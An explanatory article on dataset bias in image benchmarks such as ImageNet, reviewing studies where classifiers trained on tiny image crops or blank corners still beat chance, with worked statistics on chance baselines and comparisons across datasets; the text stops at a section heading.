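# Recognising objects from image fragments that do not show them: what it reveals about dataset bias in ImageNet and similar benchmarks

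## What do benchmark accuracy, chance and dataset bias mean?

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to a class, such as "boat" or "car", from a fixed list. Researchers compare classifiers on benchmarks. A benchmark is a public collection of pictures labelled by class, plus a rule for scoring the answers. Since 2008, researchers have repeatedly found that a classifier given only a tiny crop of each picture in these collections, often a blank-looking corner, still names the object more often than guessing would. Interpreting this result requires knowing how benchmark scores are calculated and what in a photograph, apart from the object, can raise them.

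Suppose a benchmark has 2,000 photographs, half of boats and half of cars, randomly split into a training set of 1,600 and a test set of 400. During training, a classifier adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Its test accuracy is the share of the 400 test photographs it then classifies correctly. The benchmark's makers keep those 400 out of training because a program could store all 1,600 training photographs with their labels, score 100% on them, and still be useless on any new picture.

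The split therefore reveals memorising, but not a regularity that runs through the whole collection. Suppose one photographer took all the boats with an old lens that darkens the corners of the frame, and another took all the cars with a lens that doesn't. Shuffling spreads both photographers' work over both sets, so the rule "dark corners, therefore boat" succeeds as often in the test as in training. A classifier that uses this rule can score as well as one that has learned to recognise hulls and wheels. Formally, a random split makes both sets samples from one distribution $D$ of pictures $x$ and labels $y$, and test accuracy estimates $P_D(f(x)=y)$, the probability that the classifier $f$ is right on a fresh draw from $D$. That estimate is sound, but it gives little information about accuracy on photographs that somebody else collected in another way. Dataset bias usually means regularities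 that come from how people collected a dataset, that predict its labels, and that need not hold elsewhere.

Accuracy also has to be compared with a baseline. Chance accuracy is the score expected from uniform random guessing, which is one divided by the number of classes, or 50% for boats and cars. If the classes differ in size, a better baseline is majority-class accuracy, the score from always giving the most frequent answer. With 1,800 boats and 200 cars, that is 90%, so a classifier that scores 85% is far above chance but worse than always answering "boat". On 400 test pictures, the score from random guessing between two classes has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/400}$, or 2.5 percentage points, so guessing could plausibly produce 53% but would very rarely produce 60%.

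### Context, artefacts and shortcuts

The foreground of a picture consists of the pixels that belong to the labelled object, and the background is everything else. Both can carry information about the label. There is usually water around a boat and road around a car. Visible surroundings that tend to accompany an object in the world are called context. The dark corners are an acquisition artefact, a trace of how somebody took or processed the picture. Lighting, sensor noise, compression and resizing also leave traces, most of which people don't notice.

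Networks can also pick up traces of how a picture was taken and processed. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 visual encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They looked for traces of the camera (its maker, exposure, aperture and focal length) and of later processing (JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing). For the camera tests, they covered the central 95% of every picture, which was enough to stop the encoders from recognising ImageNet objects. A simple classifier using an encoder's output could still often identify the camera's maker. Chance accuracy was 11.1% because there were nine manufacturers, and the classifier exceeded 20% with every encoder that had learned by matching pictures to text.

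Water and dark corners are both spurious cues for "boat" because they predict the label in the dataset without being part of the object. A model can turn such a cue into a shortcut, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. Most later work starts from this definition. Labelling an image "boat" because it has dark corners is a shortcut, since the rule fails when the photographers change lenses.

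Water is a harder case, because it goes with boats in most of the world, not only in the dataset. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field has no single formal definition of a shortcut feature. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) proposes splitting a predictor's input into a core part and a spurious part. During training the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but it carries none once the predictor is in use. By that standard, water is spurious for a system that will inspect boats on trailers but not for one that will watch a harbour. The looser sense counts any predictive feature outside the object, and has the advantage that one can apply it to a dataset without knowing how the model will be used.

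Ordinary training does not steer a model away from such cues. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) uses a boat and its background as an example, and proves that, for the regression models it studies, relying on a spurious correlation can lower the error on data like the training data. Benchmarks also score models on this kind of data.

### ImageNet

Most of this argument depends on the benchmark ImageNet, whose construction Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Its builders took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns by meaning. They entered each noun and its synonyms into several image search engines, in English and in translation, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to confirm that each picture showed the thing named. By August 2014 the collection held 14,197,122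 images in 21,841 categories.

In research papers, "ImageNet" usually means the smaller dataset of 1,000 classes used in an annual competition that began in 2010. From 2012, its training set had 1,281,167 images, with between 732 and 1,300 per class. Another 50,000 images were for validation, which researchers use to run their own tests, and 100,000 were for the official test. The organisers collected these additional images with the same search strategy as the training images and divided them at random between validation and test. The training and test images are therefore not a random split of one collection, but they came from the same procedure, so any regularities it produces can appear in both.

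Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose label is the classifier's first answer. Top-5 accuracy is the share whose label is among its five most confident answers, according to the survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025). Top-5 accuracy is less likely to penalise a classifier for naming a different object in a picture that shows several but has only one label. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the top-5 error of the ImageNet competition's winners fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, and gives a trained human's error as about 5%. The organisers then retired the classification contest.

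Guessing would get 0.1% top-1 accuracy on these 1,000 classes and 0.5% top-5. Majority-class accuracy is also 0.1%, because every class has exactly 50 validation images. With 50,000 images, the standard error of a guesser's top-1 accuracy is only about 0.014 percentage points, so even a very small improvement over guessing can be real. For example, an accuracy of 0.2% would be useless in practice but about seven standard errors above guessing.

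The organisers knew that an object's surroundings could help a program identify it. In 2011 they added a second task, in which a program must also draw a box around the object. Russakovsky and colleagues say this tested whether algorithms learn the object's appearance "rather than its image context". A single instance of the labelled object fills 35.8% of the picture on average, so there is plenty of context to learn from.

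### Naming the dataset

Torralba and Efros gave the first systematic demonstration of dataset bias in 2011, in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*. They began with a game of guessing which research collection a photograph came from. If each collection were a fair sample of the visual world, guesses would be little better than chance. Torralba and Efros took 1,000 training images from each of twelve collections, including ImageNet, and trained a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier of the period, to identify the collection. They tried several kinds of image summary, from small thumbnails to statistics of edges. On new images, the best version identified the right collection 39% of the time, against 8% by chance, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training data.

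Part of this is harmless, because some collections set out to record whole streets and others single objects. To reduce the effect of that difference, Torralba and Efros repeated the test using only cars cropped from five collections. The classifier named the right collection for 61% of the crops, compared with 20% by chance. The most distinctive crops included side views in Caltech-101, racing cars in ImageNet, and cars partly hidden behind small objects in LabelMe.

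They also measured how much the bias reduces performance. They trained a car classifier on each of six collections and tested it on all six, scoring by average precision. This measure ranks the test images by the classifier's confidence and reaches 100 if every image with a car comes ahead of every image without one. Random ranking would have scored around 5, since there were 50 pictures with cars and 1,000 without. The classifiers averaged 53.4 on the collections they were trained on and 27.5 on the others.

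Some of that fall has nothing to do with bias, because the collections differ in difficulty. The classifier trained on ImageNet dropped from 57.4 on ImageNet to 11.4 on SUN09, a collection of cluttered scenes, but even the classifier trained on SUN09 scored only 28.2 there. For pictures of people, classifiers trained on ImageNet scored higher on the other collections, on average, than on ImageNet, because two of the others were easy. A safer comparison keeps the test set fixed and varies the training set, and it still shows that training on a different collection usually lowers the score. The car classifier trained on the same collection it was tested on scored highest for five of the six collections, usually by a wide margin, and was less than a point behind the best on PASCAL VOC.

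Torralba and Efros suggested four causes of dataset bias. Collectors prefer certain kinds of image (selection bias), photographers take pictures of objects in habitual ways (capture bias), and labellers disagree about what a category covers (label bias). The fourth cause, negative set bias, concerns the pictures that do not show the object. In their example, nearly every photograph of a boat has water in it, so a classifier might learn to recognise the water instead of the boat. To prevent this, they suggested including many pictures of rivers, lakes and seas without boats.

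Recognising which collection a picture came from is a different task from recognising the object in it, but it can help a program choose the right label when the source varies with the class. If the boats came from a sailing magazine and the cars from dealers' advertisements, a program that could tell the magazine from the advertisements would label every picture correctly. ImageNet's classes are not divided this crudely, but its builders searched for images of each class separately, so the classes may still differ in milder ways that reflect their sources.

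### The game with modern datasets

Dataset bias also appears in very large collections. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with six of them, most drawn from the web for general training. Their main trio was YFCC (100 million pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr), CC (12 million captioned pictures from the internet) and DataComp (a billion pictures from a general web crawl). They trained a modern network on a million images from each, and it correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, where chance is 33.3%. Across all twenty possible trios of the six collections, accuracy exceeded 80% for sixteen, and the lowest was 62.8%. Twenty machine-learning researchers, with unlimited time to browse the labelled training images, averaged 45.4% on the main trio.

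As a control, Liu and He drew three fake "datasets" at random from YFCC alone. A network could memorise which picture belonged to which, up to a point, but its accuracy on new pictures was about 33%, the chance level expected when there is no real difference to find. They also degraded all the training and test images in the real datasets to remove faint technical traces. Accuracy fell to 75.1% with heavy noise and to 68.4% with pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and they concluded that the network was using more than low-level traces. ImageNetV2 is a later attempt to rebuild the ImageNet validation set by following the original procedure as exactly as possible. A classifier trained on only 8,000 images from each set told the two apart 81.8% of the time, against 50% by chance.

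To find out what the networks pick up, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, reduced the pictures in the main trio of datasets to one kind of information at a time. With their shorter training, accuracy was 82.0% on whole pictures, 73.2% on object outlines alone and 48.5% on each picture's average colour alone. They also had a model write a caption for every picture, and the captions alone gave 64% to 66%.

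Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute that networks tell the three collections apart mainly by content. The collections differ in the original size of their images, and shrinking every image to a common size leaves faint traces of the original size. They gave meaningless computer-made textures, 100 by 100 pixels, to networks trained to identify which collection a real picture came from. The networks classified between 75% and 83% of the textures as DataComp, the collection in which that size is most common. Shrinking the real pictures to half the usual width and height and then enlarging them again, which weakens such traces, cut accuracy from around 85% to around 70%. When they sorted the pictures into three groups by content, without using the dataset labels, the groups matched the datasets only 47% of the time.

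The texture experiment shows convincingly that image size alone can push a network towards an answer. The other evidence that networks rely on technical traces is weaker. Shrinking a picture and enlarging it again destroys fine detail along with the traces, and the resulting 70% accuracy is still twice chance. Sorting the pictures into three groups finds their largest differences, so it can miss smaller but consistent differences between collections. It is also hard to see how a trace of resizing would get into a written caption. These networks most likely use both content and technical traces, in proportions that nobody has yet established.

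Unlike these experiments, which test whether a classifier can tell where a picture came from, the fragment test has it predict what the picture shows from a crop too small or too blank for a person to identify the object. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) recounts an early comparison of object benchmarks in which classifiers given such crops scored above chance on every dataset tested. The crops show no recognisable part of the object, such as a hull or wheel, and often no recognisable background, such as water or road, so the classifiers must be using something other than a visible object to predict the label.

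## How does the fragment test work, and what did it first show?

That comparison of object benchmarks dates from 2015 and grew out of an experiment on photographs of faces. A face-recognition benchmark contains several pictures of each person, and a program has to identify the person in a new picture, so each person is a class. Shamir (2008), in *Evaluation of Face Datasets as Tools for Assessing the Performance*, tested whether a program could do this without seeing the face. He cut one small rectangle from the same place in every picture, usually the top left corner, and discarded the rest. He trained a classifier on the rectangles from 80% of each person's pictures and tested it on those from the other 20%. The accuracies below are averages over 50 random splits.

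| Benchmark | People | Pictures per person | Crop (pixels) | Crop's share of the picture | Chance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORL | 40 | 10 | 20×20 | 3.9% | 2.5% | 78.8% |
| JAFFE | 10 | 22 | 25×200 | 7.6% | 10% | 94% |
| Indian Face Dataset, women | 22 | 11 | 42×80 | 17.5% | 4.5% | 73% |
| Indian Face Dataset, men | 39 | 11 | 42×80 | 17.5% | 2.6% | 58% |
| Essex | 100 | 20 | 42×100 | 10.9% | 1% | 97% |
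| Yale B | 10 | 576 | 100×300 | 9.8% | 10% | 99% |
| Colour FERET | 994 | 5 | 100×100 | 2.5% | 0.1% | 13.5% |

Some of these results are better evidence than others. Shamir's abstract describes the crops as free of face, hair and clothing, but most of the ORL crops include a little clothing, and a classifier may well recognise somebody by a shirt. The Essex set has a different background for each person by design, so the 97% result is unsurprising. The Yale B crops show recognisable objects, although the background seems to be the same for all ten people. JAFFE and the Indian Face Dataset provide the best evidence, because their crops look blank and much alike. On JAFFE, the classifier still picked the right person out of ten for 94% of the crops.

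Shamir concluded that the pictures of each person share traces of how they were taken. If these traces run through the whole picture, they are also in the face area, so cropping to the face does not remove them. Chen and colleagues had argued for using only the face area in 2001, because hair and background can distort face-recognition scores.

He also suggested a way to correct the scores. Suppose a method recognises a share $C$ of the face areas, while a classifier recognises a share $B$ of blank areas of about the same size. With $N$ people in the benchmark, Shamir takes the method's actual accuracy to be

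$$P = C - \left(B - \frac{1}{N}\right).$$

With the JAFFE figures, $B$ is 0.94 and $1/N$ is 0.1, so the correction removes 84 percentage points. This is too severe, because a method that recognised every face without using the background would score 16%. The formula counts every picture that a program could have identified from the background, beyond those expected by chance, as one that the method did identify that way. Results from the blank areas alone cannot establish that. His other suggestion, to photograph each person on several different days, addresses the cause of the problem.

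### From faces to objects

Model and Shamir (2015), in *Comparison of dataset bias in object recognition benchmarks*, extended the test to nine benchmarks. Three were made in a laboratory. COIL-20 and COIL-100 show 20 and 100 objects on a turntable, and NEC Animals shows 60 toy animals, also on a turntable. The other six collect pictures from many sources, mostly the web: ImageNet, PASCAL, Caltech 101, SUN2012, Microsoft's MSRCORID, and Fifteen Scenes, whose classes are kinds of place, such as bedrooms and suburbs.

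The researchers cut a square of 20 by 20 pixels from the centre of every picture, and trained and tested the classifier only on these crops. For most benchmarks, they randomly selected 60 crops per class for training and 12 for testing. They used fewer when a benchmark had too few pictures, down to 26 for training and 4 for testing in Caltech 101. They repeated each experiment with 20 random splits and averaged the accuracies.

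The classifier was Wndchrm, a program that Shamir, Orlov and colleagues (2008) had released in *Wndchrm* for biologists sorting microscope images. It starts by using fixed formulas to compute a long list of numbers, called descriptors, from each image, whereas the deep networks that have since come to dominate the field learn what to look for in the pixels. Some descriptors summarise the average and spread of brightness, and how lopsided its distribution is along stripes of the image. Others count edges and record their directions, measure how coarse a texture is, or measure how often a pixel of one brightness lies beside a pixel of another.

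The program computes many of the same descriptors again on transformed versions of the image. The Fourier transform, for instance, represents an image as a sum of waves, so a faint repeating pattern that is hard to see in the pixels appears as one strong wave. Wndchrm also applies transforms to images that have already been transformed. The version Shamir used on faces produced 2,633 descriptors per image, and the 2015 version produced 2,885. For a crop of 400 pixels, either count is about seven descriptors per pixel.

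Most of these numbers are useless for any given benchmark, so the program ranks them by Fisher score. A descriptor scores high if its average differs a lot between classes compared with how much it varies within each class. Suppose average brightness, on a scale of 0 to 255, is 100 in the crops of one class and 101 in those of another, and individual crops rarely differ from their class average by more than 0.2. Nobody could see the difference, but the Fisher score would be very high. Model and Shamir dropped the lowest-scoring 85% of the descriptors, which leaves about 430. They computed the scores from the training crops alone, because some of the 2,885 descriptors will separate any particular set of crops by luck, and using the test crops to select descriptors would therefore inflate the measured accuracy.

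In the last step Wndchrm compares a test crop $x$ with every training crop $t$ of a class $c$. Write $x_f$ for the value of descriptor $f$ in the test crop, $W_f$ for that descriptor's Fisher score, and $T_c$ for the set of training crops of the class. The program computes

$$s(x,c)=\frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{t\in T_c}\left[\sum_f W_f\,(x_f-t_f)^2\right]^{-5}$$

and chooses the class with the closest match. Shamir, Orlov and colleagues call this quantity a distance, although with a negative exponent it grows as the crops become more alike. They settled on $-5$ by trial. Its effect is that the nearest training crops decide almost everything: if one training crop has twice the weighted squared difference of another, it counts for only a thirty-second as much. A single near-duplicate in the training set can therefore settle the answer.

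### The results

The classifier beat chance on all nine benchmarks. The table gives its accuracy on the centre crops and on crops from random places in the picture. SUN2012 has 39 classes here because Model and Shamir used only classes with at least 64 pictures. Their own table lists 42, but their chance accuracy of 2.6% fits 39.

| Benchmark | Classes | Test crops per run | Chance | Centre crop | Random location | Gain relative to chance | Gain in percentage points |
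|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COIL-100 | 100 | 1,200 | 1% | 70.6% | 63.5% | 6,960% | 69.6 |
| NEC Animals | 60 | 300 | 1.7% | 33.7% | 31.5% | 1,882% | 32.0 |
| COIL-20 | 20 | 240 | 5% | 81.1% | 75.6% | 1,522% | 76.1 |
| ImageNet | 689 | 8,268 | 0.15% | 0.69% | 0.69% | 360% | 0.54 |
| Caltech 101 | 101 | 404 | 1% | 4.5% | 4.8% | 350% | 3.5 |
| MSRCORID | 20 | 160 | 5% | 21.6% | 21.3% | 332% | 16.6 |
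| Fifteen Scenes | 15 | 180 | 6.7% | 27.5% | 27.7% | 310% | 20.8 |
| SUN2012 | 39 | 156 | 2.6% | 7.2% | 7.1% | 177% | 4.6 |
| PASCAL | 19 | 228 | 5.3% | 7.6% | 7.9% | 43% | 2.3 |

An accuracy of 0.69% looks like nothing, and Model and Shamir give no error bars, so it is worth checking whether luck could explain it. Every class in a benchmark has the same number of test crops, so chance accuracy and majority-class accuracy coincide. On ImageNet there were 12 test crops in each of 689 classes, or 8,268 in all. A guesser is right with probability $1/689$ each time and so gets 12 right on average. The standard deviation of that count is

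$$\sqrt{8{,}268\times\frac{1}{689}\times\frac{688}{689}}\approx 3.5.$$

The classifier got only about 57 of the 8,268 crops right (0.69%), but that is 45 more than the guesser. The difference is 13 standard deviations, which is too large to be luck.

PASCAL also had 12 test crops per class, so a guesser would again get 12 right on average. But an accuracy of 7.6% on its 228 crops means only about 17 were right. That is 1.6 standard deviations above chance, with a standard deviation of 3.4 crops. A guesser would do at least that well in roughly one run out of ten, so a single run on PASCAL would prove little.

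The reported figure is an average over 20 runs, which makes it more reliable than a single run, but less reliable than 20 separate samples would, because the runs reuse the same pictures. If PASCAL's pool held only the 72 pictures per class that one run needs, or 1,368 in total, and each were counted once, random guessing would get 72 right on average, with a standard deviation of 8.3. The reported accuracy of 7.6% corresponds to 104 right, which is nearly four standard deviations higher. This calculation is rough, but crops from random locations gave much the same accuracy, 7.9%, so the effect on PASCAL is probably real, though it is certainly small.

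### Which benchmark is the most biased?

Model and Shamir wanted the test to compare benchmarks as well as detect bias in each, and they name PASCAL as the least biased of the nine. That ranking depends on how one measures the gain over chance. As a proportion of chance accuracy, PASCAL's gain is the smallest, at 43%, compared with 360% for ImageNet. In percentage points, ImageNet's gain is the smallest, at 0.54, compared with 2.3 for PASCAL. In their conclusion, Model and Shamir write that PASCAL has the smallest "difference" between accuracy and chance, but this is true only of the ratio.

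Relative gain is the fairer measure for weak cues spread over all the pictures, and percentage points are fairer for strong cues in a few. If a certain brightness occurs in only half of the classes, for example, it rules out the other half. Even if it doesn't help distinguish the remaining classes, it doubles a guesser's accuracy, a relative gain of 100% whatever the number of classes. The same cue adds 5.3 percentage points on PASCAL and 0.15 on ImageNet. If instead one picture in a hundred carried a watermark that identified its class, accuracy would rise by about one percentage point on either benchmark, but the relative gain would be 18% on PASCAL and 688% on ImageNet.

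Real cues need not fit either description. One comparison in Shamir's face experiments changes only the number of classes and keeps the dataset, crops and method the same. With the first ten people in colour FERET, the classifier identified the right person for about 61% of the crops, which is 51 points above chance and about six times chance. With all 994 people, it was right for 13.5%, which is 13 points above chance and 134 times chance. Adding people therefore made FERET look less biased when measured in points above chance, but far more biased when measured as a multiple of chance.

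A fairer comparison would give each benchmark the same number of classes, for instance by running the test on many random sets of 19 ImageNet classes. Model and Shamir didn't do this, so their results don't show whether ImageNet is more or less biased than PASCAL. The ratio is the better measure of whether the crops carry any information about the class, while percentage points are better for judging how much of a benchmark score such crops could account for. On ImageNet, this classifier accounts for less than one percentage point.

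One finding holds by either measure. The three laboratory benchmarks come out well above the other six.

### What is in a centre crop?

The high scores on COIL come at least partly from the objects themselves rather than from dataset bias. When the object sits in the middle of the picture, a crop from the centre shows a patch of it. This is especially clear for COIL-20. According to Columbia University's *Access Instructions*, in the version that covers all its objects, the makers removed the background and trimmed each picture to the smallest square that contains the object, so the centre mostly shows the surface of an object such as a cup or a bowl.

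A class in COIL is also a single physical object, such as one particular cup, photographed 72 times and turned 5 degrees between photographs. Model and Shamir used 60 views of each object for training and 12 for testing. For any test view, the probability that neither neighbouring view is in the training set is $\frac{11}{71}\times\frac{10}{70}$, or about 2%. The other 98% or so of test views have a training view of the same object only 5 degrees away. The training set then contains the same patch of glaze, slightly turned, and Wndchrm's formula gives the nearest match almost all the weight. Because the task in COIL is to identify individual objects, matching the two patches is a legitimate way to identify that cup, although it would not help anyone recognise cups in general.

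Model and Shamir argue that a person cannot tell what object a crop comes from, so a program that can must be using something other than the object, which they call bias. They judged by eye that the crops were unrecognisable and report no test with viewers, although other research has studied how small an image people can recognise. They also compare a program trained on 60 labelled patches of every object in the collection with a person who has studied none. If that person cannot name a bowl from a patch of pale glaze, the patch lacks the features people use to name things, but it may still contain plenty of information about that bowl.

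The labels in Fifteen Scenes describe whole places, so every pixel belongs to the labelled thing and the pictures have no separate background. A square of leaves is fair evidence for a forest, even if it is too small for a person to recognise. The 27.5% result on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence of bias.

The fixed crop size also makes the benchmarks hard to compare. COIL-100 pictures are 128 by 128 pixels, according to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, so a crop of 20 by 20 pixels covers 2.4% of the picture. In a photograph of 500 by 375 pixels, the same crop covers 0.2%. Cutting the same share from every picture would create another problem. The crops would have different numbers of pixels, and shrinking them to a common size would damage the faint traces of camera and compression that the test is meant to detect.

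### Random locations and larger crops

Taking the crop from a random place in the picture instead of the centre barely changed the results on the six collections from many sources. On ImageNet, accuracy was 0.69% with both crops. A random crop misses the object more often than a central one, because the labelled object fills only about a third of an average ImageNet picture and photographers tend to put it in the middle. If patches of the object had supplied most of the signal, accuracy should have dropped.

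At this scale, the surroundings evidently carry about as much information as the object. That information may be context, though. A patch of green or blue can make "cow" or "boat" more likely without being recognisable as grass or water, and the random crops do not distinguish this effect from an artefact of how the images were acquired.

On the laboratory benchmarks, accuracy fell slightly, by 5.5 percentage points on COIL-20, 7.1 on COIL-100 and 2.2 on NEC Animals. For the two COIL sets, Model and Shamir rejected any random crop that was entirely black, so even the random crops usually included part of the object.

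Model and Shamir also enlarged the crops to 50 by 50 and 200 by 200 pixels and compared them with whole pictures on seven of the benchmarks, which did not include ImageNet or SUN2012. Accuracy rose with size on all seven, but less on COIL than on collections such as Caltech 101 and Fifteen Scenes. They suggest that artefacts in a small crop are already enough to identify laboratory pictures such as COIL's, so a larger crop adds little, while a larger crop of a web picture begins to show the object.

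The classifier may simply have had less room to improve on COIL-20. It was already right on 81.1% of the small crops, which left less than 19 percentage points to gain, compared with more than 95 on Caltech 101. It is also unclear what the largest COIL crops were, because a square of 200 by 200 pixels does not fit into a picture of 128 by 128, and Model and Shamir do not explain how they made them.

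### The corner of NEC Animals

To exclude the object altogether, Model and Shamir needed pictures that still had a background, and the same one in every picture. Among the three laboratory benchmarks, only NEC Animals qualified. They cut 20 by 20 pixels from the bottom right corner of each picture, which contained no part of the toy and looked the same to the eye in every crop. The classifier picked the right animal out of 60 for 33.7% of the corners, compared with 1.7% for guessing. With corners of 200 by 200 pixels, which also showed no part of the toy and looked alike, accuracy rose to 45.5%. The larger corners have a hundred times as many pixels to average over, so slight differences in brightness or noise are easier to measure.

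The paper gives 33.7% twice, once for the corner crops and once in its main table, where the description of the method implies centre crops. The two results may match by coincidence, or one figure may have been printed in both places by mistake, in which case either the centre or the corner result is missing. The main conclusion does not depend on which explanation is right, since the larger corners gave 45.5% in a separate experiment.

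The corner contains neither the toy nor any related surroundings, so the object and its context cannot explain this result. Model and Shamir conclude that the pictures contain artefacts that identify the class. They add, as Shamir had argued about faces, that the artefacts in the corner are probably present in the rest of the picture too, so a program that first cuts the object out of its background may still be using them.

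The way NEC Animals was made makes this easy to believe. Mobahi, Collobert and Weston (2009), in *Deep Learning from Temporal Coherence in Video*, created the collection to study learning from video. They filmed the toys in one continuous stream on a turntable that made four revolutions a minute, while an operator in a black glove swapped one toy for the next. They kept one frame for every 5 degrees of rotation, so all 72 pictures of an animal fit into a single 15-second turn, with neighbouring frames about a fifth of a second apart.

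Model and Shamir trained on 60 frames of each animal and tested on five others, so by the same arithmetic as for COIL, about 98% of the test frames have an immediate neighbour in the training set. Matching a blank corner to one filmed a fifth of a second earlier is much easier than recognising an animal. Such closely matched frames are mostly absent from collections like ImageNet, whose pictures of each class come from many photographers.

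Later descriptions of the 2015 study tend to apply the corner result to all nine benchmarks. In *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms*, Erukude, Joshi and Shamir (2024) write that the method took a seemingly blank piece of background from each image, with no information about the object, and that COIL-20 could still be classified without the object. In the 2015 paper, Model and Shamir invite this reading by referring in their conclusion to "seemingly identical background areas" in COIL-20 and COIL-100, although they say elsewhere that these two datasets have had their backgrounds removed. Their strict background test covers only NEC Animals. For ImageNet, they tried crops from the centre and from random locations, both of which can contain the object.

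## Do deep networks also classify fragments without the object?

Most image classifiers are now convolutional neural networks. Unlike Wndchrm, which uses fixed formulas, these networks slide small filters across a picture and learn from labelled examples what each filter should respond to. They could in principle learn to ignore traces of the camera, or pick up traces that no fixed formula measures. Dhar and Shamir (2021), in *Evaluation of the benchmark datasets for testing the efficacy*, repeated the fragment test with convolutional networks, mainly on medical pictures but also on faces and objects.

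Deep networks trained and tested on only the top left 20 by 20 pixels of each picture still classified pictures more accurately than chance. Erukude and colleagues report an accuracy of about 87.8% on Yale Faces B, where the chance level of 3.57% implies 28 people. On Kvasir, a collection of endoscopy pictures in eight classes, accuracy was 30.75%, against 12.5% by chance. Dhar and Shamir found signs of the same bias in COVID-CT (lung scans), Yale Faces A, COIL-20 and COIL-100. They recommend control experiments of this kind before anyone trusts a network's score on a medical benchmark.

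Martinez and colleagues ran the test again in *Detection and Profiling of Dataset Bias in CNN Analysis of Images* (2026) and found above-chance accuracy on background crops from a curated object collection.

### Corners of ImageNet pictures

The closest experiment to a repetition on ImageNet uses Imagenette, a subset with only ten of the 1,000 classes. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* reports results for Imagenette and five other datasets. The network was VGG16, a 2014 design with 16 layers of adjustable weights. One copy was trained on whole images and another on only their top left corners, again 20 by 20 pixels.

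| Dataset | Classes | Test pictures | Chance | Corner crops | Whole pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 10 | 1,904 | 10% | 17% | 59% |
| Natural Images | 7 | 709 | 14.3% | 27.6% | 85% |
| Caltech 20 | 20 | 368 | 5% | 12.7% | 36.6% |
| Lung CT scans | 4 | 224 | 25% | 44% | 70% |
| COIL-20 | 20 | 140 | 5% | 27.8% | 100% |
| Yale Faces | 15 | 90 | 6.7% | 17.7% | 70% |

The Imagenette result is too large to be luck. Random guessing would get about 190 of the 1,904 corners right, with a standard deviation of 13, and the network got about 324 right. Unequal class sizes can't explain the result either. No ImageNet class has more than 1,350 pictures for training and validation, and Imagenette has 13,394 pictures in all, so its largest class holds no more than about 10.1% of them.

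It also matters whether the network was trained from scratch or pretrained (already trained on another dataset, usually ImageNet itself). A network pretrained on ImageNet would have seen many of Imagenette's test pictures, corners included. Neither the thesis nor the later paper by Erukude and colleagues states which it was, but the score of 59% on whole pictures strongly suggests that the network had no pretraining. VGG16 scores over 90% on ImageNet by the top-5 measure, so a version pretrained on ImageNet should have done much better on ten of the same classes.

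Corners of web photographs are rarely blank, though, so the 17% may come from context, such as the sky around a parachute, or from how the pictures were made. The 2015 results from random locations are ambiguous in the same way. The 17% also doesn't show that networks extract more from a crop than Wndchrm did, because VGG16 had about 950 training crops per class, compared with 60 for Wndchrm, and chose among 10 classes instead of 689.

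Natural Images has a different weakness, because its classes come from several sources and a corner may reveal the source instead of the object. The thesis leaves out an eighth class, fruit, because those pictures had an artificial white background that would have revealed the class.

The COIL-20 corners may contain part of the object. If VGG16 was given the closely trimmed images, a box could extend into the corner while a ball would leave it black, so some of the 27.8% would come from the object's shape.

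### Networks trained on whole pictures

All the networks so far were crop-trained, meaning that they learned only from crops. A crop-tested network learns from whole pictures, as networks usually do in practice, and gets crops only in the test. Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* on eight collections of plant pictures, most of them for recognising diseases or weeds.

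They took four common networks (ResNet50V2, DenseNet121, InceptionV3 and VGG16), all pretrained on ImageNet, and trained each one further on 70% of a collection's whole pictures, using another 10% to decide when to stop. From each picture in the remaining 20%, they cut five squares of 20 by 20 pixels, one from each corner and one from the centre, and enlarged them to the network's input size of 224 or 299 pixels a side. The networks then classified these squares without further training.

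The table shows averages over the four networks and, for crops, over the five positions as well. The range runs from the worst combination of network and position to the best. The last column shows the results of a second test, which used equal numbers of pictures from every class. Dalal and colleagues ran this test only on the four collections with the largest gains.

| Dataset | Classes | Chance | Whole pictures | Crops | Range for crops | Crops, with classes balanced |
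|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 2 | 50% | 92.2% | 91.1% | 85.6–92.4% | Above chance for two networks |
| DeepWeeds | 9 | 11.1% | 68.1% | 51.7% | 51.3–55.0% | Near chance |
| OpenSprayer | 2 | 50% | 93.4% | 70.2% | 58.4–80.6% | Above chance for all four |
| Cassava | 5 | 20% | 71.3% | 33.6% | 16.0–55.8% | Above chance for one network, barely for another |
| Sugarcane | 11 | 9.1% | 77.5% | 16.9% | 11.4–22.8% | Not run |
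| PlantVillage | 15 | 6.7% | 87.5% | 12.9% | 9.1–19.1% | Not run |
| Oxford 102 Flower | 102 | 0.98% | 86.2% | 1.7% | 0.6–3.9% | Not run |
| PlantDoc | 27 | 3.7% | 44.0% | 3.7% | 2.0–7.1% | Not run |

Dalal and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the crops is above chance for six of the eight collections. They call the bias "high" where the average gain over chance is at least 10 percentage points. WeedCrop and DeepWeeds have by far the largest gains, about 41 points each, but these come almost entirely from unequal class sizes.

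### The largest class

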